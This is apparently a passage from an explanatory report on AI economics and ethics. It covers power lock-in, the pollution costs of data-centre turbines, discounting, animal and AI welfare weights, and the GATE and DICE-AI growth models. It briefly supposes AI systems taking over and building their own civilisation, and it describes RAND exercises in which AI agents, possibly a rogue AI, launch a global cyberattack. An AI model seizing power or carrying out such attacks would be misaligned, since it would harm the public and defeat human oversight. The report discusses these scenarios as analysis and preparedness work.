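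Concentrated power could last for related reasons. Rivals have brought down many governments, but a single world government would have no foreign rivals. AGI might also develop medicine that let the government's leaders live indefinitely. Several powers could also keep their positions if defence became much easier than attack. But a leader who lives for ever can still change their mind, and MacAskill accepts that a dictator might choose to give up power.

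Even human extinction may not have a lasting effect on whether a civilisation exists, although nobody would be left to reverse it. MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth at more than 50%, provided most other mammals survived. He also thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If these replacements were as good as human civilisation, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it seems. Similarly, AI systems that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own, so whether the takeover was a lasting loss would depend on how the value of that civilisation compared with that of a human one.

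These probabilities are MacAskill's guesses, and no government has lasted long enough to provide direct evidence. Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could make this century the most important in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Researchers can still test parts of the claim, such as whether an AI system keeps its goals through repeated retraining and whether its overseers can detect a change. But a permanent regime has to withstand every threat, including rebellion, invasion, natural disaster, faults in its AI and a leader's change of mind. If each of these five has a 0.01% chance of ending the regime in a given year, the regime has less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If it faced only one of these threats, it would have a 37% chance.

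Old governments may fall less often than young ones because fragile governments fall early and only the sturdy ones are left, even if no government ever becomes more secure. A lower rate of collapse among old governments in historical records is therefore not enough to show that governments entrench themselves over time. Historians would also have to show that particular governments did something that lowered their own risk.

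### What history shows about persistence

Economic historians have looked for effects lasting centuries. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) studied a forced labour system that Spain ran in parts of Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. She compared districts on either side of its old boundary and found that household consumption is now about 25% lower in the districts that had to send workers. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) found that German towns that attacked Jews during the Black Death were also more violent towards Jews in the 1920s. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

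The main statistical criticism of studies that link modern outcomes to historical events is that neighbouring places resemble each other. A hundred towns in a few regions provide far less evidence than a hundred independent observations, and a test that ignores this will find strong links between unrelated things. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly, 2019) re-examined 27 of these studies from leading journals, replacing the historical variable with artificial data that had similar values in nearby places but no connection to history. In many of the studies, the artificial data explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. Many of the reported effects are therefore much less certain than the published statistics suggest, though they may still be real.

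Selection bias is a further problem because researchers tend to study events that seem to have had lasting effects. Suppose 1,000 medieval events each had a 1% chance per year of losing their influence. Two or three would still have an effect 600 years later, and a historian who studied only those would greatly overestimate how long effects usually last. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad uses persistence research to support the view that most actions make no large, lasting difference. He accepts there may be exceptions, such as the American survey that mapped about 95% of the large asteroids near Earth for $70 million.

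Even one well-documented case of an effect lasting 600 years would tell us little about the annual rate at which effects end, because an effect has a 55% chance of lasting that long if the rate is 0.1% and a 99.9% chance if it is 0.0001%. In Tarsney's model with space settlement, however, the research is worth less than a thousandth of the benchmark at the higher rate and 47 million times the benchmark at the lower rate.

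## Deciding whose gains and losses are counted

An effect can last for centuries and still not influence a decision, because the calculation leaves out those who bear it. The effect may lie outside the model boundary, lie inside it but not be measured, or be measured but given no weight. A group of gas turbines in Mississippi is an example of all three.

### Three ways to go uncounted

Gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, near the Tennessee state line, power Colossus 2, a data centre run by the AI company SpaceXAI. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the turbines' nitrogen oxides cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, a loss worth $49 million. Fitting every turbine with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which treats exhaust gas, would prevent about 88% of these deaths. Mississippi doesn't require SCR on turbines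 it treats as temporary.

An official who counts only harm to Mississippi leaves out about 82% of the deaths, which occur in other states. An official who counts only the harm during a turbine's permitted stay leaves out the harm it does at its next site. Either omission reverses the conclusion about whether to fit SCR to a new turbine.

| Harm counted | Period counted | Benefit per dollar spent on SCR |
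|---|---|---|
| All states | 30 years, the turbine's working life | $1.49 to $1.62 |
| All states | 2 years | $0.33 to $0.34 |
| All states | 1 year | $0.18 |
| Mississippi only | 30 years | $0.27 to $0.29 |

SCR also releases some ammonia, which forms harmful particles. Counting that harm lowers the figure in the top row to between $1.20 and $1.47, which still exceeds the cost.

Some of the pollution also went unmeasured. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor to have been active recently is 25 km away, outside the area where levels rose most, which has 116,000 residents. Qiang and colleagues had to use satellite data instead.

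The US Environmental Protection Agency's economic analysis of its new gas turbine standards quantifies extra pollution but gives it no weight. The standards, issued in January 2026, relax the emissions limit for one class of large, efficient turbines. The EPA (2026) valued the savings to operators at between $3.6 million and $15 million a year. It estimated the extra nitrogen oxides at 282 to 563 tons in 2032 but put no money value on them. The EPA expects stricter limits on other turbines to more than offset this pollution by then, but it did not put a money value on that benefit either.

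A cost-benefit calculation multiplies each effect by a price and adds up the results. It leaves out effects outside its boundary, records unmeasured effects as no change, and multiplies effects without weight by zero. Each omission affects the decision as a price of zero would, and an automated optimiser using the same sum would give the harm no weight. The remedies differ. Counting deaths in Tennessee requires a wider boundary, detecting the pollution requires a monitor, and comparing tons with dollars requires a price.

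### Who is left out

Assessments that survey only an AI product's users leave out the people who label its training data or screen it for violent and sexual material. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) reports clinical interviews with content moderators, who do similar screening, and concludes that the work may put some of them at higher risk of mental illness. Nobody examined the moderators before they started the work, so their problems may predate it. The American comparison group included data labellers, so the study provides little evidence about labelling that involves no disturbing material.

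Residents near data centres live with noise and air pollution. Conventional data centres can produce low-frequency noise above 60 decibels in nearby communities, according to *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (2026), but there is little research on the health effects. Researchers know more about air pollution. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health estimated health damage of $53 million to $99 million a year from one Virginia data centre with its own gas turbines. *Health-Informed Computing* (2024) projects about 1,300 deaths nationwide from data centres in 2028 if the industry grows quickly.

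As with productivity, such figures need to be compared with an alternative. Qiang and colleagues found that the Southaven turbines do about as much total health damage per unit of electricity as the regional grid, which still burns coal. But generating the power on site brings more nitrogen dioxide into the southern neighbourhoods of Memphis, where many residents are poor.

Future people bear much of the damage from greenhouse gases. In *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, Muller (2026) put the pollution damage from American data centres at $24.6 billion in 2025, about 80% of it from greenhouse gases. He calculated that if AI raises US output by 0.5%, the damage from its electricity use equals 2.4% of the gain. This is a reasonable argument that AI is worth its pollution overall, but it doesn't show that those who gain will compensate those who lose, including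 people not yet born, who cannot ask for compensation.

Even the direction of AI's effect on animals is uncertain. Cameras and AI software on a farm can spot sick chickens early, which helps the birds. The same tools can also let one worker look after more birds in more crowded sheds. A farmer's accounts would record either change only through its effect on costs and sales.

AI systems themselves are the most doubtful case. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. On a common view, this requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and nobody knows whether any AI system is sentient. If none are, testing or shutting down a system harms nobody except perhaps its users, but if some are, a company could be harming a very large number of beings without counting that harm in its assessments.

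### Ways to include them

One option is a **shadow price**, a value that an analyst assigns to something with no market price or a misleading one. For risks to life, analysts normally use the value of a statistical life. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from the American economics institute Resources for the Future, gives an example. If people will pay $10 on average to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 × 100,000, or $1 million. Muller used $10 million.

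At Southaven, the $49 million of damage from about 1,900 tonnes of nitrogen oxides is roughly $26,000 a tonne. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on a new turbine costs about $13,000 to $14,000 for each tonne it removes over 30 years, by the EPA's costing method. A regulator who used $26,000 as the shadow price would require SCR, and one who used a price of zero would not.

When an analysis relies on a shadow price, one disputed number can determine the result. Muller's total falls from $24.6 billion to $9.9 billion if a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society $50 instead of $190. In Ye and colleagues' simulations, the cost of a tonne depends on how much AI speeds up growth.

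Prices based on what people will pay also favour the rich, who can pay more. **Distributional weights** correct for this by counting a pound as worth more to a poorer person. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a report for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend weights that rise as income falls, with an exponent of 1.25, so halving income multiplies the weight by 2^1.25, or about 2.4. Suppose an AI pricing tool saves £150 for a household on £40,000 a year and costs £100 for a household on £20,000. The unweighted sum is a gain of £50, but if the richer household has a weight of 1, the weighted sum is a loss of about £88.

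The usual objection to giving more weight to poorer households' gains and losses is that governments can help these households more cheaply through taxes and benefits. That is a good reason to leave out the weights only if the government actually does so. Analysts who do use weights also have to avoid correcting for low income twice. Muller, for example, uses the same value of a statistical life for everyone, which already values poor people's safety at more than they could pay.

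**Separate reporting** in physical units, such as deaths or tons, avoids the disputed price and lets readers apply their own. It works well when people agree on the size of an effect but not on its value. But a minister who sees a saving of $7 million next to 500 tons of nitrogen oxides has no way to compare them, and Resources for the Future argues that regulators will then tend to choose rules that are too weak. Reporting deaths as well as tons would help, because most people find deaths easier to weigh. *Health-Informed Computing* proposes that data centres report health effects along with their energy use.

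A **hard limit** prevents anyone from accepting a harm in exchange for profit. SpaceXAI's permanent power plant at Southaven must keep its nitrogen oxide emissions to 2 parts per million, and an inspector can check this without putting a value on a life. But someone has to choose the limit, and the company has no reason to reduce harm below it. The EPA wrote that people widely see its air-quality standards as the line between clean and unacceptable air. Resources for the Future replies that fine particles also cause deaths below that line.

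Limits can also be expensive. In Ye and colleagues' model, if AI has a modest effect on growth, climate costs cancel 3.6% of AI's economic gains under the best carbon price and 10.6% under a strict limit of 2°C of warming. This comparison assumes the model's estimate of climate damage is right, and doubt about such estimates is one reason to want a limit.

The remaining option is a **representative** with a formal role in the decision. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies' decisions but cannot overrule them. Unlike the other methods, a representative can raise harms that no analyst thought to include. But future people, animals and AI systems can't choose their representative or dismiss a bad one. Even living people may be heard too late. When Delaware and Maryland formally petitioned the federal government about pollution from other states,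 a final decision took about two years. Temporary turbines can be installed within months and removed within about a year, so they could be gone before a decision that slow.

### Discounting

Discounting reduces the weight of gains and losses by a fixed percentage for each year they lie in the future, so even a loss that an analyst has valued in full can count for almost nothing if it is distant enough. At an annual rate r, a loss of 1 unit t years from now counts as 1/(1 + r)^t today. If the loss is 100 years away, it counts as 0.37 at a rate of 1% and 0.02 at 4%.

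Governments often build the rate from the Ramsey formula, r = δ + ηg, which combines two reasons for discounting:

- δ is pure time preference, the rate at which later wellbeing counts for less simply because it comes later.
- ηg is the wealth effect. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, people in the future will be richer, and an extra pound will matter less to them. The number η measures how quickly its value falls as people get richer.

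HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the UK government's guidance, sets δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%, and adds 1% for catastrophic and other risks, which gives a discount rate of 3.5%. Freeman and Groom recommend 3%, mainly because they introduce a 0.5% deduction for the chance of rare economic disasters, which makes saving for the future more worthwhile. The Treasury has since announced a cut to 3%, as the radio station WDEZ reported.

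The wealth effect is hard to apply to AI because AI may change growth itself. With Freeman and Groom's values for δ and η, growth of 1.5% gives a discount rate of 2.4% before any allowance for risk, and growth of 4% gives 5.5%. An analyst who expects AI to make everyone rich will therefore give less weight to a fixed money loss in 2100. But if the loss comes from an AI disaster that makes people poorer, the same reasoning gives it more weight.

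Freeman and Groom make an exception of this kind for projects that pay off mostly when society is in trouble, such as preparing for pandemics. For these, they recommend a discount rate that starts at 1.5% and, like the rate for ordinary projects, falls over time. A benefit in year 100 would then count for 34% of its full value, compared with 8% for an ordinary project. Measures against AI catastrophes seem to qualify by the same reasoning.

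The dispute over pure time preference is moral. Those who want δ to be zero argue that a person's date of birth is no more relevant than their place of birth. With δ at 0.5%, a death in 100 years counts as 61% of a death today, even if the two people are equally rich and their deaths equally certain. In his 2006 review of climate change for the UK government, the economist Nicholas Stern argued that pure time preference is indefensible when a project irreversibly transfers wealth from the future to the present.

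Defenders of a positive rate point out that people prefer benefits sooner, and argue that a government should respect its citizens' preferences. This argument is weak here because it relies on how people treat their own future. A person who puts off saving harms only themselves, whereas an AI company's emissions harm other people. Defenders also argue that a zero rate could require huge sacrifices from people alive today, because a small yearly benefit to an endless series of generations would outweigh almost any present loss. This argument is stronger, but it may be a reason to cap what they owe rather than to value later lives less.

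Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting. Their most common answer for pure time preference was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. They agreed more about the overall discount rate, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. But a benefit a century away keeps 37% of its value when discounted at 1% a year and only 5% at 3%, a sevenfold difference.

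The choice of δ matters less than the debate about it might suggest. Under current Treasury guidance, in which the discount rate falls over time, a loss in year 100 counts for about 5% of its undiscounted value. Setting δ to zero raises this to 8%. The Treasury asks analysts to show both results for projects lasting more than 50 years. Freeman and Groom would replace this test with a table of undiscounted gains and losses for each period, so that ministers can debate fairness separately. For AI policy, such a table would keep a large loss in 2126 visible whatever rate the analyst chose.

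### Weights across species and uncertain minds

Discounting weights people's gains and losses by when they occur, but comparing a chicken's with a person's requires a further weight. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated such weights for 11 farmed species from their welfare ranges. A species' welfare range is the difference between the best and worst experiences its members can have, divided by the same difference for humans. The estimates assume that only pleasure and pain matter, and that equal amounts count equally in any species.

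Nobody can measure the intensity of a shrimp's pain directly, so the researchers started from theories of what pleasure and pain evolved to do, such as helping an animal learn or choose. They picked more than 100 indicators of these abilities and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each. They then combined the evidence in several models and adjusted the results for the chance that some animals experience time faster than humans and the chance that the species is not sentient.

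| Species | Median | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The median for chickens means that a chicken's experiences at a given moment can be about a third as intense as a human's, after allowing for the chance that it feels nothing. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person.

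The ranges are extremely wide, and they still don't capture all the uncertainty. The researchers recorded most traits as present or absent, although many come in degrees. They also find it implausible that bees rank above salmon, but they kept the result because they had no principled way to change it. They estimate that someone who thinks things other than pleasure and pain also matter might cut the figures by up to about two-thirds. Rethink Priorities calls the numbers "placeholders", which seems fair.

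This method would not transfer easily to AI systems. It relies on what pain evolved to do, and AI systems did not evolve as animals did. It also treats behaviour as evidence of feeling, but a language model learns from text in which people describe their feelings, so it can produce similar descriptions whether or not it feels anything. If a model did not mention feelings, that would be poor evidence that it had none, because a company can train it not to discuss the subject.

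Counting AI minds is just as difficult. If a company runs one model in a million conversations at once, there might be one subject, a million or none. Even with an agreed weight per subject, the total could vary by a factor of a million, before considering how intense the experiences were. A company that could create such beings cheaply could also make their welfare outweigh that of humans in any calculation that simply added up welfare. For now, a shadow price for AI welfare would be little better than a guess. Reporting possible effects on AI welfare separately and taking cheap precautions, such as storing a retired model instead of deleting it, are easier to defend because they do not require a weight.

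### False precision and the price of zero

The EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air because it believed its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". That criticism is fair for one of its methods, which applied a single national average to every ton of pollution, even though a ton released near a city does more harm than one released in a desert. Critics could argue much more strongly that welfare ranges give a false sense of precision.

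Resources for the Future answers that the EPA still publishes compliance costs in dollars, though these are uncertain too. Leaving out only the benefits makes every rule look worse than it is. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* similarly argues that people who refuse to compare species still compare them, but without examining how. A farm that ignores its chickens' welfare has in effect given it a weight of exactly zero.

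Leaving an effect out is not neutral, but that doesn't mean that any number is better than none. A median taken from a very wide range can make a guess look like a measurement. It is better to use such a range to calculate the weight at which the decision would change.

Suppose an AI system saves an egg producer €5 million a year by letting it keep a million hens in more crowded sheds. The crowding makes each hen worse off by 10% of the distance between a neutral life and the worst life a hen can have. If society values a year of healthy human life at €50,000, the harm equals the saving when a hen's welfare range is 0.001 of a human's. The 5th percentile estimate for chickens is 0.002, which puts the harm at €10 million. The producer can therefore reject the system without knowing whether the true welfare range is 0.01 or 0.8, although someone who is nearly certain that hens feel nothing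 could still disagree.

With a million shrimp instead of the hens, the same range would put the harm between zero and €5.7 billion. That is too wide to settle the case, and an analyst who reported only the median harm of €155 million would hide this from the producer.

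## Building a model: two simulations of AI and the economy

An egg producer's choice can be worked out in a page of arithmetic, but an economy is harder to model because its parts affect each other. Growth pays for investment in AI, AI changes growth, and both affect the climate, which in turn affects the economy. Analysts use several kinds of model to follow these feedback loops, and a model that suits one question can be useless for another.

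### Five kinds of model

| Kind | Question it can answer | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Where does a trend lead if it continues? | Repeated measurements of the same thing |
| Task-based growth accounting | How much does output rise if machines take over certain tasks? | Each task's share of costs, and the saving on it |
| Integrated assessment | How do AI, the economy and the climate affect one another? | An estimate for every link between the parts |
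| Agent-based simulation | What happens when many different firms and households react to each other? | Rules for how each of them behaves |
| Scenario exercise | What would decision-makers do in a crisis, and what would they lack? | A plausible story and people with relevant experience |

Extrapolation needs the least theory. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with AI models released at different times. Each year of progress in the best models cut the time per task by 8%. If that continued for ten years, a ten-hour task would take about 4.3 hours, but extrapolation includes no explanation of why the trend should continue.

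Task-based models divide the economy's work into tasks that either people or machines can do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, applied this method to American industries and found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. They estimate that it accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Researchers can also use such models to explore policies. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, simulated a task-based model under many assumptions and found that wages and labour's share of output could move largely independently, so a policy that raises one need not raise the other.

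An agent-based simulation gives every firm and household its own rule of behaviour. It would suit Citrini's spiral, in which layoffs at one firm reduce another firm's sales. The result would depend on details such as how far sales must fall before a firm cuts staff, and there is little evidence on how firms that use AI agents decide when to do so.

Scenario exercises use people instead of equations. RAND runs a series called Day After AGI, in which participants advise the US president during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario is meant to be both an acute crisis and a sign of larger changes to come. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations so far.

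*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about AI-designed viruses, with 119 participants. Participants' advice depended on a few judgements, such as whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them.

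The exercises can therefore show which facts a decision depends on. The cyberattack runs give a good reason to learn to trace attacks quickly, but no evidence of how likely such an attack is. Girven, who works on the series, says its goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

Written scenarios have a similar use. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, describes five futures in which officials can test a policy. The office scored each one from 1 to 5 on capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It deliberately left out mostly favourable futures, and the two scenarios with the most capable AI score only 1 and 2 for cooperation. Officials would need a sixth scenario to test a policy that relies on close international cooperation on advanced AI.

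### How GATE works

Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) in March 2025. It is an integrated assessment model, which joins sub-models from different fields in one system of equations. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three modules that form a loop.

The first module turns investment into effective compute, which is the number of calculations that AI chips can perform, adjusted for how efficiently software uses them. Better chip designs help only when someone buys new chips, whereas better software gets more out of every chip already installed. At the 30% yearly depreciation the paper cites, a company that buys no chips for a year keeps 70% of its hardware. If software efficiency doubles in that year, in line with past estimates, the company's effective compute still rises by 40%. The model also makes rapid expansion expensive, because chip factories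 take about two years to build, and it slows progress as hardware and software approach their limits.

The next module uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks that AI can automate. It ranks all tasks from easiest to hardest to automate. Once compute passes a starting level, every tenfold increase automates the same additional share. For example, if AI can do 20% of tasks at that level and needs 100 million times as much compute to do them all, each tenfold increase adds 10 percentage points and each doubling adds about 3. Up to a point, companies can also give a trained model more computing time per problem instead of doing a larger training run.

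The last module turns automated tasks into output. AI systems act as "digital workers" who do the same job as people on any automated task. The model combines the amounts of all tasks, T(i), into a total labour input:

T = (∫T(i)^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, as in GATE's default of −0.65, doing more of one task cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. The tasks that only people can do then limit total output. Economists call such tasks bottlenecks or weak links.

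The formula gives an upper limit on how much partial automation can increase total labour input. If a share f of tasks is automated and digital workers are unlimited, total labour input is multiplied by (1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ) when displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and by (1 − f)^(1/ρ) when they cannot.

| Share of tasks automated | Largest multiple if workers move | Largest multiple if they cannot |
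|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 345 | 35 |

Output rises by less than this at first, because it also depends on buildings, machines and land. Some of the extra output then pays for more chips and research, which automate more tasks.

This loop can produce extremely fast growth. In *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, Epoch AI reported growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year while automation is under way. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. With the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely even though they helped build the model.

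### The planner who runs GATE's economy

GATE includes a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy and, in the basic version, knows exactly how automation will unfold. The planner divides output between consumption, chips, research and other capital, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. The aim is to maximise one representative household's wellbeing from consumption, added up over time and discounted.

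Potlogea and Ho report that, in GATE, the best investment in AI for 2025 alone would have been $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. For comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project was a commitment of $500 billion. GATE's figure is so high because of its planner. People worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year from work, so a planner who is certain that AI can eventually do all of it will spend a great deal to make that happen sooner.

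Two add-ons make the planner more like real investors. One makes the planner undervalue research, as a company does when rivals can copy its discoveries. The other makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. Potlogea and Ho tested them with a planner who counted only a tenth of the value of research and saw a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. Initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. When they also prevented displaced workers from changing tasks, growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

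That test is weaker than it looks because it adds doubt only to the planner's beliefs. In *GATE*, the true automation curve always reaches 100%. The planner may invest cautiously in case automation stops at 30%, but no run with this add-on simulates an economy in which it does.

Potlogea and Ho take the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that the model may be wrong. This conclusion is hard to avoid because the model's planner values only consumption. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, pointed out that AI research also creates risks that companies do not pay for, such as loss of control of weapons and political instability. GATE leaves these risks out too. If they are large enough, slowing AI development could be better for society, but GATE's planner would never slow it for that reason.

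*GATE* lists many other simplifications, and three of them matter especially here:

- **A static set of tasks.** New kinds of work for people cannot appear. In past waves of automation they did, and they could delay or prevent full automation.
- **One dimension of algorithmic progress.** All better software counts as more effective compute. A trick that halves the cost of translation therefore also brings AI closer to performing surgery.
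- **No market structure.** The model has no competing companies, wages, prices or interest rates. It cannot show whether a dominant company would hold back a new system, or what would happen to pay.

Golub added that ρ is fixed, although the way people and AI work together will probably change. An AI that does routine work for lawyers today might supervise them later.

Potlogea and Ho note that some critics think GATE overestimates growth because it ignores the slow spread of new technology and the need for robots, while others think it underestimates growth because it leaves out AI's effect on science outside computing. This disagreement is a fair reason to avoid extreme confidence either way, but it doesn't show that the errors cancel, since one could be many times larger than the others.

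Epoch AI tells users to treat the results as conditional on their assumptions, not as its own forecasts. It also warns that the software may fail to find the planner's best plan for some settings, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether the results jump. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) says that calibration with real-world data still has to be done. GATE is therefore most useful for showing that a few widely used assumptions can together produce explosive growth, so a reader who thinks this absurd has to say which assumption is wrong.

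### How DICE-AI works

GATE has no climate damage apart from a distant limit on the heat that computers can release. DICE-AI, which Ye and colleagues used to show that AI raises emissions on balance, treats AI much more simply but includes a full climate. It adds AI in four places to DICE-2023, the latest version of a well-known model in which a planner weighs economic growth against the damage from warming.

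**Growth.** AI speeds up productivity growth, but the effect shrinks as new ideas become harder to find. Automation also raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital. That share starts at 30% and is capped at 34% in one version of the future and 40% in the other.

**Emissions** equal (1 − Ω) × (σK + σ′K′), where K is ordinary capital, K′ is AI capital, and σ and σ′ are the emissions per dollar of each. AI capital pollutes more per dollar but becomes cleaner faster until 2050. Ω is the share of emissions that AI prevents, for example by running factories more efficiently, and it can rise to 10%.

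**Damages.** The loss of output grows with the square of warming. Without AI's help, 3°C costs 3.1% of output.

**Adaptation.** AI reduces that loss, for example through better flood warnings. A very large stock of AI capital would cut the damage at 3°C of warming from 3.1% to 1.8% of output. Ye and colleagues assume that AI achieves half of this reduction by 2050.

They ran the model for two futures, one in which AI resembles earlier information technology and one in which it resembles an industrial revolution. Both assume weak climate policy, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year.

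| | No AI | AI like information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person in 2100, before climate damage | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes of CO2 | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Gain from AI, as a share of consumption | – | 7.6% | 87.2% |
| Climate cost of AI, as a share of consumption | – | 1.6% | 23.2% |
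| Share of the gain lost to climate costs | – | 21% | 27% |

In the information-technology future, a larger economy adds 12.8 billion tonnes a year by 2100 and computing adds 9.9 billion. Useful applications then remove about 8 billion. In the industrial-revolution future, computing adds 40.4 billion tonnes, almost twice as much as the wider economy does.

AI adds only 0.1°C of warming by 2100, despite a 23% rise in yearly emissions, because warming depends on total emissions over time and most of the extra emissions come late in the century. Warming peaks after 2100, at 5.4°C without AI and 6.4°C with AI that resembles information technology, so an analyst who stopped at 2100 would see only a tenth of the eventual effect.

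In the model, a 2°C limit on warming raises the best rate of AI investment in 2100, even though AI pollutes. The rate rises from 3.3% to 3.7% of output in the information-technology future, and from 5.1% to 12.7% in the other, because warming damages the future economy in which AI would earn its return. This is a good reason to join climate and economy in one model, although the result applies to a planner who looks many decades ahead, and a company that expects its chips to last five years has little reason to consider the climate of 2100.

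### Two futures and 2,000 runs

Ye and colleagues ran the model 2,000 times for each range they report, varying three uncertain numbers: how much AI helps people adapt, how quickly AI capital becomes cleaner, and how much AI applications cut emissions. They drew each number from a bell-shaped distribution based on published estimates.

The last of these, the cut in emissions from applications, varies from about 2% to 18% across the middle 90% of its distribution. A rough calculation puts emissions in 2100 at 69 to 83 billion tonnes in the information-technology future and 101 to 121 billion in the industrial-revolution future, if nothing else changes. These ranges don't overlap, and the gap of 35 billion tonnes between their central figures is wider than either range. The speed at which AI capital becomes cleaner also matters, especially in the industrial-revolution future, but Ye and colleagues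 conclude that the choice of future is the deeper source of uncertainty about warming.

Two million runs would have located the edges of each range more precisely, but each run would still have used the economic assumptions of a single future. Someone who saw only the range around 76 billion tonnes could easily mistake it for all the uncertainty about AI's emissions.

The two futures share the same equations, so the difference between them is strictly still parameter uncertainty, but nobody has a defensible probability distribution for the parameters that differ. For the industrial-revolution future, Ye and colleagues used three precedents, in which growth rose by factors of 2.5, 2.24 and 2.08. The last is the digital revolution after 1970, so information technology serves as a model for both the modest future and the transformative one. World growth after 1970 had many other causes, and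 three before-and-after comparisons cannot separate their effects from those of information technology.

The differences between DICE-AI and GATE illustrate structural uncertainty. In DICE-AI, human workers always earn at least 60% of income, so adding more machines brings diminishing gains. In GATE, digital workers can eventually replace people in every task, and the economy can keep expanding by building more of them. None of the settings in the 2,000 runs turns one model into the other. Someone who read only DICE-AI would take 4.1% as the upper end for growth, while GATE raises the possibility of growth above 20% but doesn't show how that would affect the climate.

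The damage function, the equation that links warming to lost output, matters even more for some questions. Ye and colleagues tried two published alternatives. In the information-technology future, climate costs cancel 5% of AI's gains with the mildest function, 21% with the standard one and 106% with the harshest. Under the harshest, AI with weak climate policy leaves the world worse off. The finding that climate costs cancel "one-fifth" of the gains therefore depends on an assumption unrelated to AI. It also depends on the assumption that AI helps with adaptation, for which there is no direct evidence yet. Without that help, the share rises to 36%.

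The model's boundary leaves out several further effects. Ye and colleagues say that they do not represent:

- income distribution
- energy as a separate industry
- the details of how companies produce AI
- the way AI's benefits spread through markets

The first omission is a problem because automation in DICE-AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital. The model has only one household, which both works and owns everything, so this shift does not count as a harm. A future in which everyone gains 7.6% gets the same score as one with the same average consumption in which investors gain much more and many workers lose.

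### Why estimates of growth differ

The growth rates in these models cover only part of the very wide range of published estimates. Ye and colleagues collected estimates of AI's effect on productivity, including those of the economists Daron Acemoglu, Jonathan Haskel, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios for total output, including one from the bank Goldman Sachs and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects AI to transform the economy within years. The table converts all these figures to a common period, but they measure slightly different things, so only the large differences between them are meaningful.

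| Source | Published estimate | Extra output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.53% or 0.66% in total | 0.5% to 0.7% |
| Haskel | 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points a year | 1% to 5% |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% in total | 7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 to 1.3 percentage points a year | 7% to 14% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | About 20% in total | 20% |
| Aschenbrenner | Growth of 30% a year by 2030 | Over 1,000%, if it lasted ten years |

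Some of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* multiplies the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9%), the rise in productivity on those tasks (175.1%) and labour's share of costs (57%) to get 20%. Acemoglu used a similar method, but he counted only tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years and assumed much smaller savings. If his task and labour shares were the same as the other study's, his 0.66% would imply a productivity gain of only about 6% on each task.

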